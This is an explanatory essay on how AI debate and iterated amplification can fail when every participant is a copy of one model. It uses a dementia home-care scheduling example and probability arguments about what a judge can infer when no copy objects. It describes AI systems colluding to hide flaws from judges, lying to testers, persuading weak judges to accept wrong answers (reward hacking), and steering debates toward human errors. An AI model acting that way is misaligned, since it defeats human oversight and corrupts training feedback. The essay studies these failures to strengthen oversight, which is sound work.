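# Shared blind spots in AI debate and amplification built from copies of one model

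## How debate and amplification are meant to bring flaws to light

Debate and iterated amplification are methods of training AI systems on questions too hard for the people supervising the training. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, gives the parts to copies of an AI model and builds an answer from the replies. The model then learns to give such answers on its own. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018. Both address scalable oversight, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as the problem of providing accurate feedback during training despite human judges' limited skills and time.

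### Why it is hard to judge a more capable system

A machine-learning model learns from a training signal, such as a label, a score, or a judgment that one output is better than another. For some tasks a program can produce the signal. For example, it is easy to write code that checks who won a game of Go. For most useful tasks, people have to produce it by showing the model what to do or rating what it did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a harder group of tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the situation to tell whether a model is doing them well. Developers could wait several years to see how the economy grew, but a model learns very slowly from such delayed feedback. They could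 also reward something easy to measure, such as reported user satisfaction, but then the model may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, reach the same difficulty by a different argument. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting pictures. They cannot perform others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but can recognise when the task is done well. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. A second system could point it out, but the judge must then decide whether the objection is correct, and the objection may have a flaw of its own that somebody must point out. In debate, this exchange continues until the judge has enough information to decide.

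Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that the contract does what the client wanted. If a second system picks out a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a person can check those lines quickly. Debate and amplification both rely on this division of labour, in which AI systems find flaws and a person has the easier job of assessing them.

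A judge working alone is also badly placed to find the flaws that matter most. Training on human feedback optimises a model's work to look correct to human judges, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, so the errors that remain will resemble the ones people miss. Missing them does more damage than raising a false alarm. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas mistakenly rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

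### A debate, step by step

Irving and colleagues define the basic game by five rules.

1. Both debaters, Alice and Bob, see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater maximises its own probability of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

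The judge needs instructions for choosing a winner, and the paper's example is to pick the agent who "said the most useful true thing". This version doesn't assign the debaters sides, though many later experiments do. Where people don't have time to judge every debate, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of them. After training, the debate is optional. The model can answer without debating because it has learned to give answers that stand up to an opponent's objections.

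The paper's worked example starts from the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers "Alaska". The judge learns very little from this answer alone, because a better destination may exist. Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, and he takes the lead. Alice then overtakes him by pointing out a hidden flaw in Bali, that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali possible again.

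The debate ends when it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly and the other debater resigns, seeing nothing further that would change the judge's mind. The judge can't tell when this has happened from how certain they feel. They may have thought Bali was obviously right after Bob's first answer because they had forgotten about the passport, then thought Alaska was obviously right after Alice's objection because they had never heard of the expedited service.

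Irving and colleagues deliberately leave out much that is relevant to the choice, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. If Alice had responded to "Bali" by switching to Hawaii, she ought to lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her original answer. The full case for any answer is a tree of every argument and counterargument, which is far too large to show to a person, so a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a single game of Go between strong players, which gives evidence about who plays better even to a spectator who could not evaluate the moves. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect play, one path is enough for a limited judge to settle a very large class of problems. With imperfect players the inference is weaker, because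 the judge has to assume that a debater who passed over an objection had no good objection to make.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The rules somewhat favour the refuter, because a debater who lies has to defend every statement it makes, while the opponent needs to refute only one. Irving and colleagues want the judge to rule against a debater for a single exposed flaw, even if its other points still stand. If the claim is true, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible and to look for whatever the other has missed. They say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

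Their own evidence was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge, an image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the liar had to name its false digit in advance. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had fixed one player as honest, so every lie was contested. The experiment doesn't show whether a debater free to choose its own position would contest a lie at all.

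In the vacation debate, the decisive step is Alice's second statement. The judge learns of the passport problem only because Alice mentions it, and of Bob's correction only because Bob does. Nothing else in the five rules would bring up either one. More recent evidence suggests that this kind of criticism accounts for most of what debate adds. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

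"Debate" can also refer to cooperative multi-agent debate, a different technique in which several models read one another's answers and revise them towards agreement, often with a majority vote at the end. It has no judge and no reward for winning, so the models gain nothing by exposing flaws in one another's answers.

### Amplification, step by step

Unlike debate, iterated amplification has no opponents. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, calls it by its other common name, iterated distillation and amplification, after its two alternating phases. In the amplification phase, a person and several copies of a model work together as a system that is more capable than the model alone. In the distillation phase, training compresses what that system can do into a single new model.

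Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. Irving and colleagues, who came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, separate the work into three roles:

- The questioner takes a question and produces subquestions.
- The answerer takes a question and produces an answer. Each copy that answers a subquestion is a subagent.
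- The checker takes the original question, the subquestions and their answers, and assembles a final answer.

At first the person asks the questions and checks X's answers. To compare two designs for a city's public transit system, the person might ask one copy of X to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their total cost, and a third to search for risks or possible problems with each. Each of these tasks can be split again. Cost, for example, can be divided into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person then has to weigh the replies, which involves value judgements such as what kinds of risk are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn to make these judgements during training, along with gaining factual competence.

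The training loop consists of four processes that run in parallel.

1. The system draws a question, and the person answers it with X's help: the person asks a subquestion, X answers, and after a fixed number of such exchanges the person gives a final answer. The system records every step.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict the person's decisions, meaning both the subquestions and the final answers.
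3. H′ takes the person's place, and together with X it answers many more questions, which yields a large stock of question-and-answer pairs.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly, without the subquestions.

At first, X answers at random, so it doesn't help the person. The person can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help on easy questions, the person can answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too, and so on. The person and X together stay slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to imitate the combined system. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the procedure as training a model M to imitate a person who answers questions with access to M. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person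 would have concluded.

There is little evidence that it does go well. Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. X learned almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training used tens of millions of labelled answers. Christiano and colleagues say these results do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world problems. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed amplification among the techniques that had not been evaluated on realistic tasks, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats which tasks can usefully be split as an open question.

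Amplification brings a flaw to light only if all three roles handle it correctly. Suppose one of the transit designs puts its only depot on a flood plain. The questioner must ask something that leads to the flood plain, which in the example is the request to search for risks or possible problems. The subagent that receives the request must mention the flood plain, and the checker must treat it as a reason against the design. If the subagent replies that it found nothing serious, the person sees only that reply, and the omission can pass into the answers X trains on next.

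Amplification offers less protection here than debate. No subagent gains by contradicting another, and Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage because nobody has to manage conflicting incentives among the copies. The person who asks the questions provides an independent check only at first, because H′ soon takes over most of that work and a sophisticated X may eventually choose the subquestions as well. Irving and colleagues suggest borrowing from debate by training the questioner as an adversary that tries to expose inconsistencies in the answerer's replies.

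### Why the participants are copies of one model

Amplification uses copies by definition, because the model X improves by imitating a team of one person and several copies of X. The team only has to do somewhat better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues write that ten copies that together perform 10% better than one would still provide a useful signal.

The five rules of debate allow Alice and Bob to be different models. The main reason to use copies of one model is to make them equally strong. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways that he cannot refute, and then the central claim fails. Irving and colleagues observe that designers can easily make the debaters equal by giving them the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a network responds. Some asymmetry remains because one debater speaks first, but the designers can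 let both speak at once or run the debate twice, reversing the order the second time.

The other reason is that copies can train each other. In self-play, a model competes against a copy of itself, so its opponent is suitably difficult at every stage. A beginner only has to beat another beginner, and as one side improves, the other faces a harder task. By 2018, self-play had already produced very strong players of Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, and debate could use the same methods. Irving and colleagues also propose letting each debater read the other's internal activations, so that in effect one agent competes against itself. They expect this to make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

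Later work has mostly kept using one model for both debaters. Hubinger describes debate as training a model to win against a copy of itself, and in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the agent being trained consists of both players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on human judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides.

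In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out a full training run of this kind. They trained one Gemini model on mathematics problems in two roles, a generator that writes a solution and a critic that argues against it. A weaker model, which was not trained, acted as judge and voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. Each batch contained examples of both roles, and both updated the same weights. Without a critic, the generator gradually learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The balance between the roles was delicate, since in early runs without a word limit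 the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. The run is good evidence that a model can find many of the mistakes made by a copy of itself. However, each solution to these problems ends in a number that is either right or wrong, so the two roles have little room to differ over what counts as a mistake.

Shared weights make Bob as able as Alice, which helps protect against an opponent who lies skilfully. But they don't help when neither debater has learned a relevant fact, or when neither would think an objection worth making. In the vacation debate, suppose both copies overlook how long it takes to get a passport. The judge reads "Alaska", then "Bali", then perhaps some remarks about beaches, and chooses Bali as if the passport were already in hand. The person comparing transit designs is in the same position if a subagent overlooks a serious risk and reports that it found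 none. Both schemes rely on some participant to tell the judge about a flaw, so they offer little assurance when all the participants are copies of one model and none of them raises it.

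## What counts as a shared blind spot

Debaters or subagents may leave a flaw unmentioned for several reasons, and these call for different repairs. Only some of them are blind spots.

### A schedule that sends strangers

A hypothetical home-care agency looks after 400 elderly people, many of them with dementia. Each client gets three visits a day for washing, meals and medicines. The agency asks an AI system for a schedule, and the system assigns the nearest free carer to every visit. Travel costs are low and carers arrive on time. But the nearest free carer keeps changing, so a client with dementia meets a stranger each day, often one who has come to undress and wash her.

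Suppose that every copy of the model weighs cost and punctuality, but none weighs continuity of care, meaning that the same few carers keep visiting each client. In a debate, Alice proposes the nearest-carer schedule and Bob proposes a variant with slightly shorter drives. They argue about traffic and overtime, and the judge picks a winner on those grounds. In amplification, the person asks one subagent about cost, another about lateness and a third about problems for clients. The third replies that eleven visits may start late.

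Human planners do consider continuity. *Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* (2024) treats it as a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable schedule must meet. *A biobjective Home Care Scheduling Problem with dynamic breaks* (2024), which studies a company in north-west Spain, grades each pairing of carer and client on six levels, based on continuity and how well the two get on.

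Families have more practical reasons to care about keeping the same staff. For *Living well with dementia*, Bastholm-Rahmner, Schmidt-Mende and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 family carers in Sweden, some of whom had given up home care because the staff kept changing. Bereaved carers in *Health and social care services for people with dementia at home* described coming to trust a stranger over repeated visits. A review of earlier research, *Exploring how triads of people living with dementia*, found that patients, families and professionals all valued continuity, partly because familiar staff made confusion less likely.

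The copies in this example are imaginary. A current model may well bring up continuity, since people have written so much about it. The example is useful because the flaw is easy to recognise once someone mentions it.

### The definition

A shared blind spot is a flaw that no participant raises, all for the same reason. Either none of them thought of it, or none of them considered it a flaw.

A *flaw* is something that people would count against the answer if somebody pointed it out and they thought it over. They may not notice it unaided, so people can have blind spots too.

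*Every participant* means everyone the scheme relies on to point out the flaw. In debate, these are the two debaters. In amplification, they are the questioner, the subagents and the checker.

The phrase *the same underlying reason* rules out coincidence. If Bob overlooked continuity by chance, a second debate would probably bring it up. If he overlooked it because of something in the weights he shares with Alice, later debates will probably miss it too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the arithmetic for safety techniques in general. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they will all fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

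### Four reasons for silence

A flaw may go unraised for any of these reasons:

1. **Nobody notices it.** The copies never consider how many different carers a client will see.
2. **The copies notice it but do not count it as a flaw.** They can see that the client will meet a stranger each day, and they regard this as acceptable. This is a value error, a disposition to accept something that people, on reflection, would count as a flaw.
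3. **A copy counts it as a flaw but would not win by raising it.** Bob thinks the strangers are a serious problem, but expects the judge to care only about cost.
4. **The copies withhold it by agreement.** Alice and Bob both know about the problem and cooperate to keep it from the judge. This is collusion.

Only failing to notice and failing to count are blind spots. In the other two situations, some copy already has the objection and would raise it under different circumstances.

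When a debater leaves out a flaw because raising it would not help it win, the cause is the judge or the rules. Carro and colleagues, for example, assigned each debater a statement to defend, told it that winning was the primary objective and forbade it to concede. Under such instructions, a debater can't volunteer a flaw in its own schedule. Its opponent can point out the flaw, but gains little by doing so if the opponent's schedule sends just as many strangers. A judge with a settled bias against the objection would also give debaters little reason to raise it. The remedy is to change the debate's setup, for instance by instructing the judge differently or by letting debaters abandon a bad position. The model may not need to know more about dementia care.

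Collusion, by contrast, occurs because the participants expect to do better by protecting each other than by exposing each other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but saw that this would invite collusion. Nobody has a definition of honesty precise enough to check, so the pair could tell consistent lies and both be rewarded. A zero-sum game gives neither debater a reason to protect the other. Dung and Mai still consider collusion a central concern for debate, and they extend the concern to amplification, where systems working on different subtasks might collude. The remedies are to keep the participants' interests opposed, limit their opportunities to coordinate, and look for signs of an agreement.

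None of this helps with a shared blind spot, because neither debater is hiding anything. Letting each debater read the other's internal activations, as has been proposed, might expose a lie that Alice tells deliberately. But if neither copy regards the strangers as a problem, Alice's activations will contain no suppressed objection for Bob to find.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar distinction when discussing AI systems that do safety research. It sets aside scheming, in which a system strategically pursues a hidden objective, and argues that research by systems that are not scheming would still contain systematic errors that nobody detects. A safety review can easily omit this possibility. Dung and Mai discuss seven general failure modes, including collusion and deception, but have no separate entry for honest copies that all overlook the same thing, though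 they say their list is not exhaustive.

### The naming test

A copy that never thought of continuity looks the same from outside as one that thought of it and judged it unimportant. Mentioning the missing consideration to the model and seeing how it responds can distinguish the two.

The test should take place outside any debate, so that the model has no debate to win. The tester first shows the model the schedule and asks for everything that counts for or against the schedule. If continuity of care is missing from the list, the tester states neutrally that clients with dementia see a different carer each day under this schedule. The tester then asks whether this counts against the schedule, and how much.

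If the model now agrees that continuity matters, it had failed to think of it during the debate. A checklist, or a person who mentions continuity at the right moment, could fix this. If the model still dismisses the point, its judgement is at fault and reminders will do little. If continuity was on its list from the start, its absence from the debate was not a blind spot, and the tester should look for an explanation in the rewards or in collusion. A colluding model, however, might lie to the tester as well.

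Agreement alone is weak evidence, because a model trained on human approval may agree with whatever the tester seems to be hinting at. The tester can check for this by also naming something irrelevant, such as the colour of the carers' cars, and by asking for a new schedule. If the model really takes continuity into account, the new schedule should include some longer drives to achieve it.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a model can be good at judging moral considerations without being good at noticing them. They asked six language models to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public then compared these answers with human ones. On twelve published scenarios,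 which mostly made the relevant features obvious, four models were better than non-expert people at identifying them. On twelve new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, no model was better than people at this, and three were significantly worse. The weakest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score implies that assessors would prefer the human answer about 59 times in 100. No model differed significantly from people at explaining why features mattered or at drawing a conclusion.

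Kilov, Hendy and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned well once they had the relevant features. If so, the more common fault is failing to notice a feature, which is also the easier fault to repair. But nobody told a model which feature it had missed and asked again, so the experiment was not quite a naming test. Two of the three models that were worse at identifying features were also significantly worse at weighing them. Each model weighed its own list, so a poor list may have lowered its weighting score, and we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

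These models are also old now. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones on 1,000 scenarios, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but had little effect on the content of the lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, lists made with and without distractions had an average similarity between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with between 0.57 and 0.69 for lists about unrelated scenarios.

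This is encouraging about distraction but provides little evidence about blind spots. A model that gave the same generic answer every time would look perfectly stable, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, and so would a model that left continuity out of every list.

The naming test also has a more basic limit. It can diagnose a blind spot only if somebody has already thought of the missing consideration. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, makes the same complaint about existing tests. They cover only the features their designers anticipated, and no general method exists for working out which features of a new situation matter.

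### Three hard cases

**The model dismisses the point but gives a reason.** The tester raises continuity, and the model replies that half the carers resigned last month, so no schedule could send clients carers they know. The agency can check this claim about staffing. The tester should then ask what the model would do with enough carers. If it would keep the same carer with each client, its judgement is sound, and it had either overlooked continuity or left it out as pointless to mention. If it would still send whoever is nearest, it has a value error, and the resignations were not why it dismissed continuity.

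**The model agrees and then misses the next consideration.** One man in the Swedish interviews said that a male carer the couple did not know came one evening to wash his wife. She was so distressed that they had to send the carer away, and she refused help from male carers. Suppose the tester names continuity, and the model agrees and revises the schedule so that the same man comes every evening. The model has passed the test for continuity but still has a blind spot about who should do intimate care. It would probably agree about that too if anyone mentioned it. Naming a consideration corrects only that one omission, and good judgement may require a great many considerations.

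**People disagree about whether there is a flaw.** Bastholm-Rahmner and colleagues heard that some people with dementia do not care which carer comes, while others need to know the person, especially for washing. In *Person-centered dementia care in home care services*, clients with dementia were satisfied overall, and the quality of their relationship with the staff seemed to matter more to them than continuity, though one said that with new staff "you have to break the ice". If the model is told that strangers provide the care and answers that this is acceptable, the test records a dismissal, even though the model is right for some clients.

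People who disagree about how much continuity matters could still agree that the planner should have found out what each client wanted. If they do, failing to ask is a flaw by everyone's standards, and copies that never suggest asking share a blind spot. A model doesn't have this blind spot if its answer is "some clients mind, and this one has told us she doesn't."

People will sometimes remain divided even after reflection. The definition then gives no answer, so it would be unfair to charge the model with a value error for taking either side. Experts may not settle the question either. In 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers did no better than other people on any of the five tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that splitting up hard research questions will leave some parts on which human experts disagree. It is still harmful if the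 model's copies all stay silent about a disputed question, because the judge never learns that it is disputed.

### Who else shares the error

How much a scheme can still catch depends on how far the error extends beyond the debaters or subagents.

**Only the debaters or subagents share it.** In this case, the person judging the debate or asking the questions cares about continuity. The judge could spot the problem unaided in a short schedule, but probably not in one with 8,400 visits a week. For very long answers, Irving and colleagues propose that debaters reveal only small parts, and the parts Alice and Bob choose will be about drive times. The basic rules also give the judge no turn to ask about anything else.

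Amplification does better in this case. The person can ask how many different carers one client will see this month. A subagent that doesn't value continuity can still count, so it answers "nineteen", and the person draws the conclusion. This works as long as a person is asking the questions and thinks to ask this one.

**An AI judge shares the blind spot too.** The judge may be another copy of the debaters' model, or a model trained to predict people's verdicts. A model trained this way learned from debates in which no copy mentioned continuity, so it has seen no verdicts on the subject. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues say that using one language model to judge another's moral sensitivity is like having students mark each other's homework.

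One safeguard is to compare a person's verdict on a debate with the AI judge's verdict on the same debate, which Irving and colleagues suggest as a way to measure how closely the two match. This can fail here because the transcript contains nothing about strangers, so the person and the judge may agree perfectly. To notice the omission, the person would have to examine the schedule itself. In amplification, the model that replaces the human questioner may keep asking about the number of carers if the person used to ask about it, but otherwise it has no such example to copy.

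Both schemes can still catch flaws outside the shared error, such as a carer booked for two visits at once or a client whose insulin visit is missing. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic's advantage over the judge helped only when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A critic may well have that advantage in finding double bookings, but it has none on continuity, where it and the judge share the same blind spot.

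**People can share the blind spot too.** Perhaps the agency's managers have always measured miles and minutes, and the model learned scheduling from their records. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same pattern in research, where AI systems share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and everyone works from the same assumptions and methods. The strangers are still a flaw because the managers would accept the point if they heard it, but no one in the debate or amplification will raise it.

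*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes partial protection against human error by letting Bob overrule the human answers to a small fraction of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold if people were wrong about those questions. The proposal assumes that human errors are rare, and the post warns that debaters might steer towards the questions that people get wrong. An idealised Bob with unlimited ability would find the right answers to overrule, but a real Bob who has never thought of continuity might miss them.

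Otherwise the correction has to come from outside the scheme. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The home-care agency might learn of its mistake when families cancel, as some did in Sweden. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that developers of very capable AI may not get such a chance, because the first sign of an error could be harm from a system they have already deployed.

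## What a judge can infer when no copy objects

Suppose ten copies of a model examine the home-care agency's schedule and none of them reports a serious flaw. The judge should trust the schedule more, but how much more depends on how often the copies miss the same flaws. Dung and Mai's arithmetic covers the two extremes, in which failures are independent or always coincide, but copies of one model probably fall in between.

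### The probability that every copy misses a flaw

Consider an answer that does have a flaw. Let b be the chance that the flaw falls in the shared blind spot, where no copy will ever raise it. If it falls outside, let m be the chance that any given copy misses it, and suppose that these misses are independent. The chance that n copies all stay silent is then

P(silence | flaw) = b + (1 − b) × m^n

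As n grows, the second term shrinks quickly but the first stays the same, so the chance that no copy objects to a real flaw never falls below b, however many copies the judge consults.

Suppose b = 0.1, m = 0.3, and one answer in five is flawed. Suppose also that copies never make false objections, so no copy objects to a sound answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is flawed when no copy objects is 0.2 × P(silence | flaw) / (0.2 × P(silence | flaw) + 0.8).

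| Silent copies | Chance that all of them miss a real flaw (b = 0.1) | Chance of a flaw after silence (b = 0.1) | Chance of a flaw after silence (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 2.4% | about 1.5 in a million |

The blind spot contains 27% of the flaws that a single copy misses, but practically all of those that ten copies miss, so an eleventh copy would add almost nothing. The silence of many copies multiplies the odds of a flaw by b, which here lowers them from 1:4 to 1:40.

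Engineers use a formula of the same form for duplicated safety equipment. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) describes the Atwood model, in which all N parts of a group fail with probability μρ^N + ω. The first term covers shocks that each part may or may not survive, and ω covers shocks that destroy every part at once.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a similar result about voting. Condorcet's classical jury theorem holds that a majority of independent jurors, each right more often than not, becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List object that real jurors all see the same evidence, which may mislead them all. If an innocent person's hair blows onto the crime scene, a larger jury won't help. In their model, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority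 approaches but never exceeds the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, and the evidence misleads one time in twenty whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Then even a unanimous verdict from ten million jurors can't make guilt more than 95% likely. Shared weights limit copies in the same way, because all the copies judge the truth through the same weights, as jurors do through the same evidence.

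### When more silence is worse

So far, extra copies have been useless at worst. If copies sometimes make false objections, extra silent copies can actually reduce the judge's confidence.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses police line-ups to show that unanimous agreement can be weak evidence. Suppose that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Witnesses make many mistakes even in a fair line-up, so a long run of unanimous identifications starts to suggest a biased one. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three.

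Suppose each copy wrongly objects to one sound answer in ten, independently of the others, but on one answer in ten, good or bad, a shared cause makes every copy approve. If the other figures stay the same, the chance of a flaw falls to 3.7% when four copies all approve, then rises to 5.7% with ten copies and nearly 11% with twenty. Without the shared cause, twenty copies would rarely all approve even a good schedule, so when they do, the shared cause is more likely than not at work. A judge who knows that the copies tend to nitpick should be a little suspicious when none of them objects.

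### The effective number of independent opinions

A common way to measure the damage is to ask how many independent opinions the copies are worth. Suppose n copies each give a verdict, their errors all have the same variance v, and any two copies have error correlation r. The variance of their average error is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. Independent copies would give v / n. The correlated copies are therefore worth

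n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes this formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r and never passes it. If r = 0.5, two copies are worth 1.3 independent opinions, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of copies is worth more than 2. If r = 0.01, a hundred copies are worth about 50, and the limit is 100. Kohli's nine AI judges, from seven families of models, had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth about 2.2.

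The formula describes how much an average varies, which is not quite what a debate judge needs to know. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how often a majority will be right. It can be even more misleading when no copy objects. With b = 0.1 and m = 0.3, two copies' misses have a correlation of 0.19, so the formula treats ten copies as equivalent to 3.7 independent ones. If 3.7 independent copies each missed 37% of flaws, they would all miss the same flaw about 2.5% of the time, but the ten copies all miss it 10% of the time. A judge who relied on the effective number would therefore put the chance of a flaw after silence at 0.6%, a quarter of the correct value.

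Average correlation also does not show which copies fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in one group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

### A ceiling on wrong majorities

Let Z be the share of copies that are wrong about a randomly chosen question, with mean p below 1/2 and variance σ². The judge can use p and σ² alone to put an upper limit on how often the majority is wrong, without knowing how errors are distributed. If the majority is wrong, Z is at least 1/2, so it exceeds its mean by at least a = 1/2 − p.

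Choose any number t that is zero or more. Whenever Z − p is at least a, the square (Z − p + t)² is at least (a + t)². That square has an average of σ² + t². A quantity that is never negative can't reach a given level more often than its average divided by that level, so the chance of a wrong majority is at most (σ² + t²) / (a + t)². The value of t that makes this limit as low as possible is σ²/a, and it gives

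P(wrong majority) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (1/2 − p)²)

This is Cantelli's inequality (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality) applied to votes. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) expresses σ² as the rate at which two randomly drawn voters are both wrong, minus p². With many copies, σ² is close to r × p × (1 − p).

Suppose each copy is wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors. Then σ² is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and (1/2 − p)² is 0.16, so the majority is wrong at most 5.3% of the time (0.009 / 0.169). If the judge knew only the error rate, the best general limit would be twice that rate, or 20%.

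In the worst case that reaches this ceiling, exactly half the copies are wrong on about one question in nineteen (counting a tie as a wrong majority), and on the other questions each copy is wrong 7.75% of the time. A given amount of correlation does the most harm to a majority vote when it makes just enough copies wrong to form a majority, rather than all of them. So *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a note by an independent student, isn't quite right for majorities when it describes the worst case as a blind spot that makes every source of evidence fail at once.

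For silence, however, the note's description is exactly right. Silence requires every copy to miss the flaw, so the threshold rises from 1/2 to 1. In the running example, one copy misses 37% of flaws and two copies both miss 18.1%, so σ² is 0.181 − 0.37², or 0.044, and (1 − 0.37)² is 0.397. The ceiling on silence from a very large number of copies is therefore 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.397), or 10%, which is the value of b. So if the judge knows only how often one copy misses a flaw and how often two miss it together, a shared blind spot is the most pessimistic explanation.

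### Why testing one copy at a time cannot reveal b

A second model might have no shared blind spot but be a little less careful than the model in the example, with b = 0 and m = 0.37. A single copy of either model misses 37% of flaws, so any test that scores copies one at a time will give both models the same result, however many flaws it uses. But ten copies of the example model all miss a real flaw one time in ten, while ten copies of the second model all miss one about once in 20,000 times. If none of the ten copies objects, the chance of a flaw is about 2,000 times higher with the example model.

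Engineers have the same difficulty with equipment. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), they generally know a lot about how often a part fails and very little about how often parts fail together. They often describe this dependence by Fleming's beta factor, the share of a part's failures in which the whole group fails. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) reports that the beta factor is still the default in safety standards. In the running example, it would be 0.1 / 0.37, or 27%.

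To find b, a tester has to show the same flaws to several copies and record which copies miss which flaws. If the tester plants 200 flaws and shows each to ten copies, all ten should miss about 20 of them with the first model and almost certainly none with the second. Testing only two copies is much less informative, because both are expected to miss 36 flaws with the first model and 27 with the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

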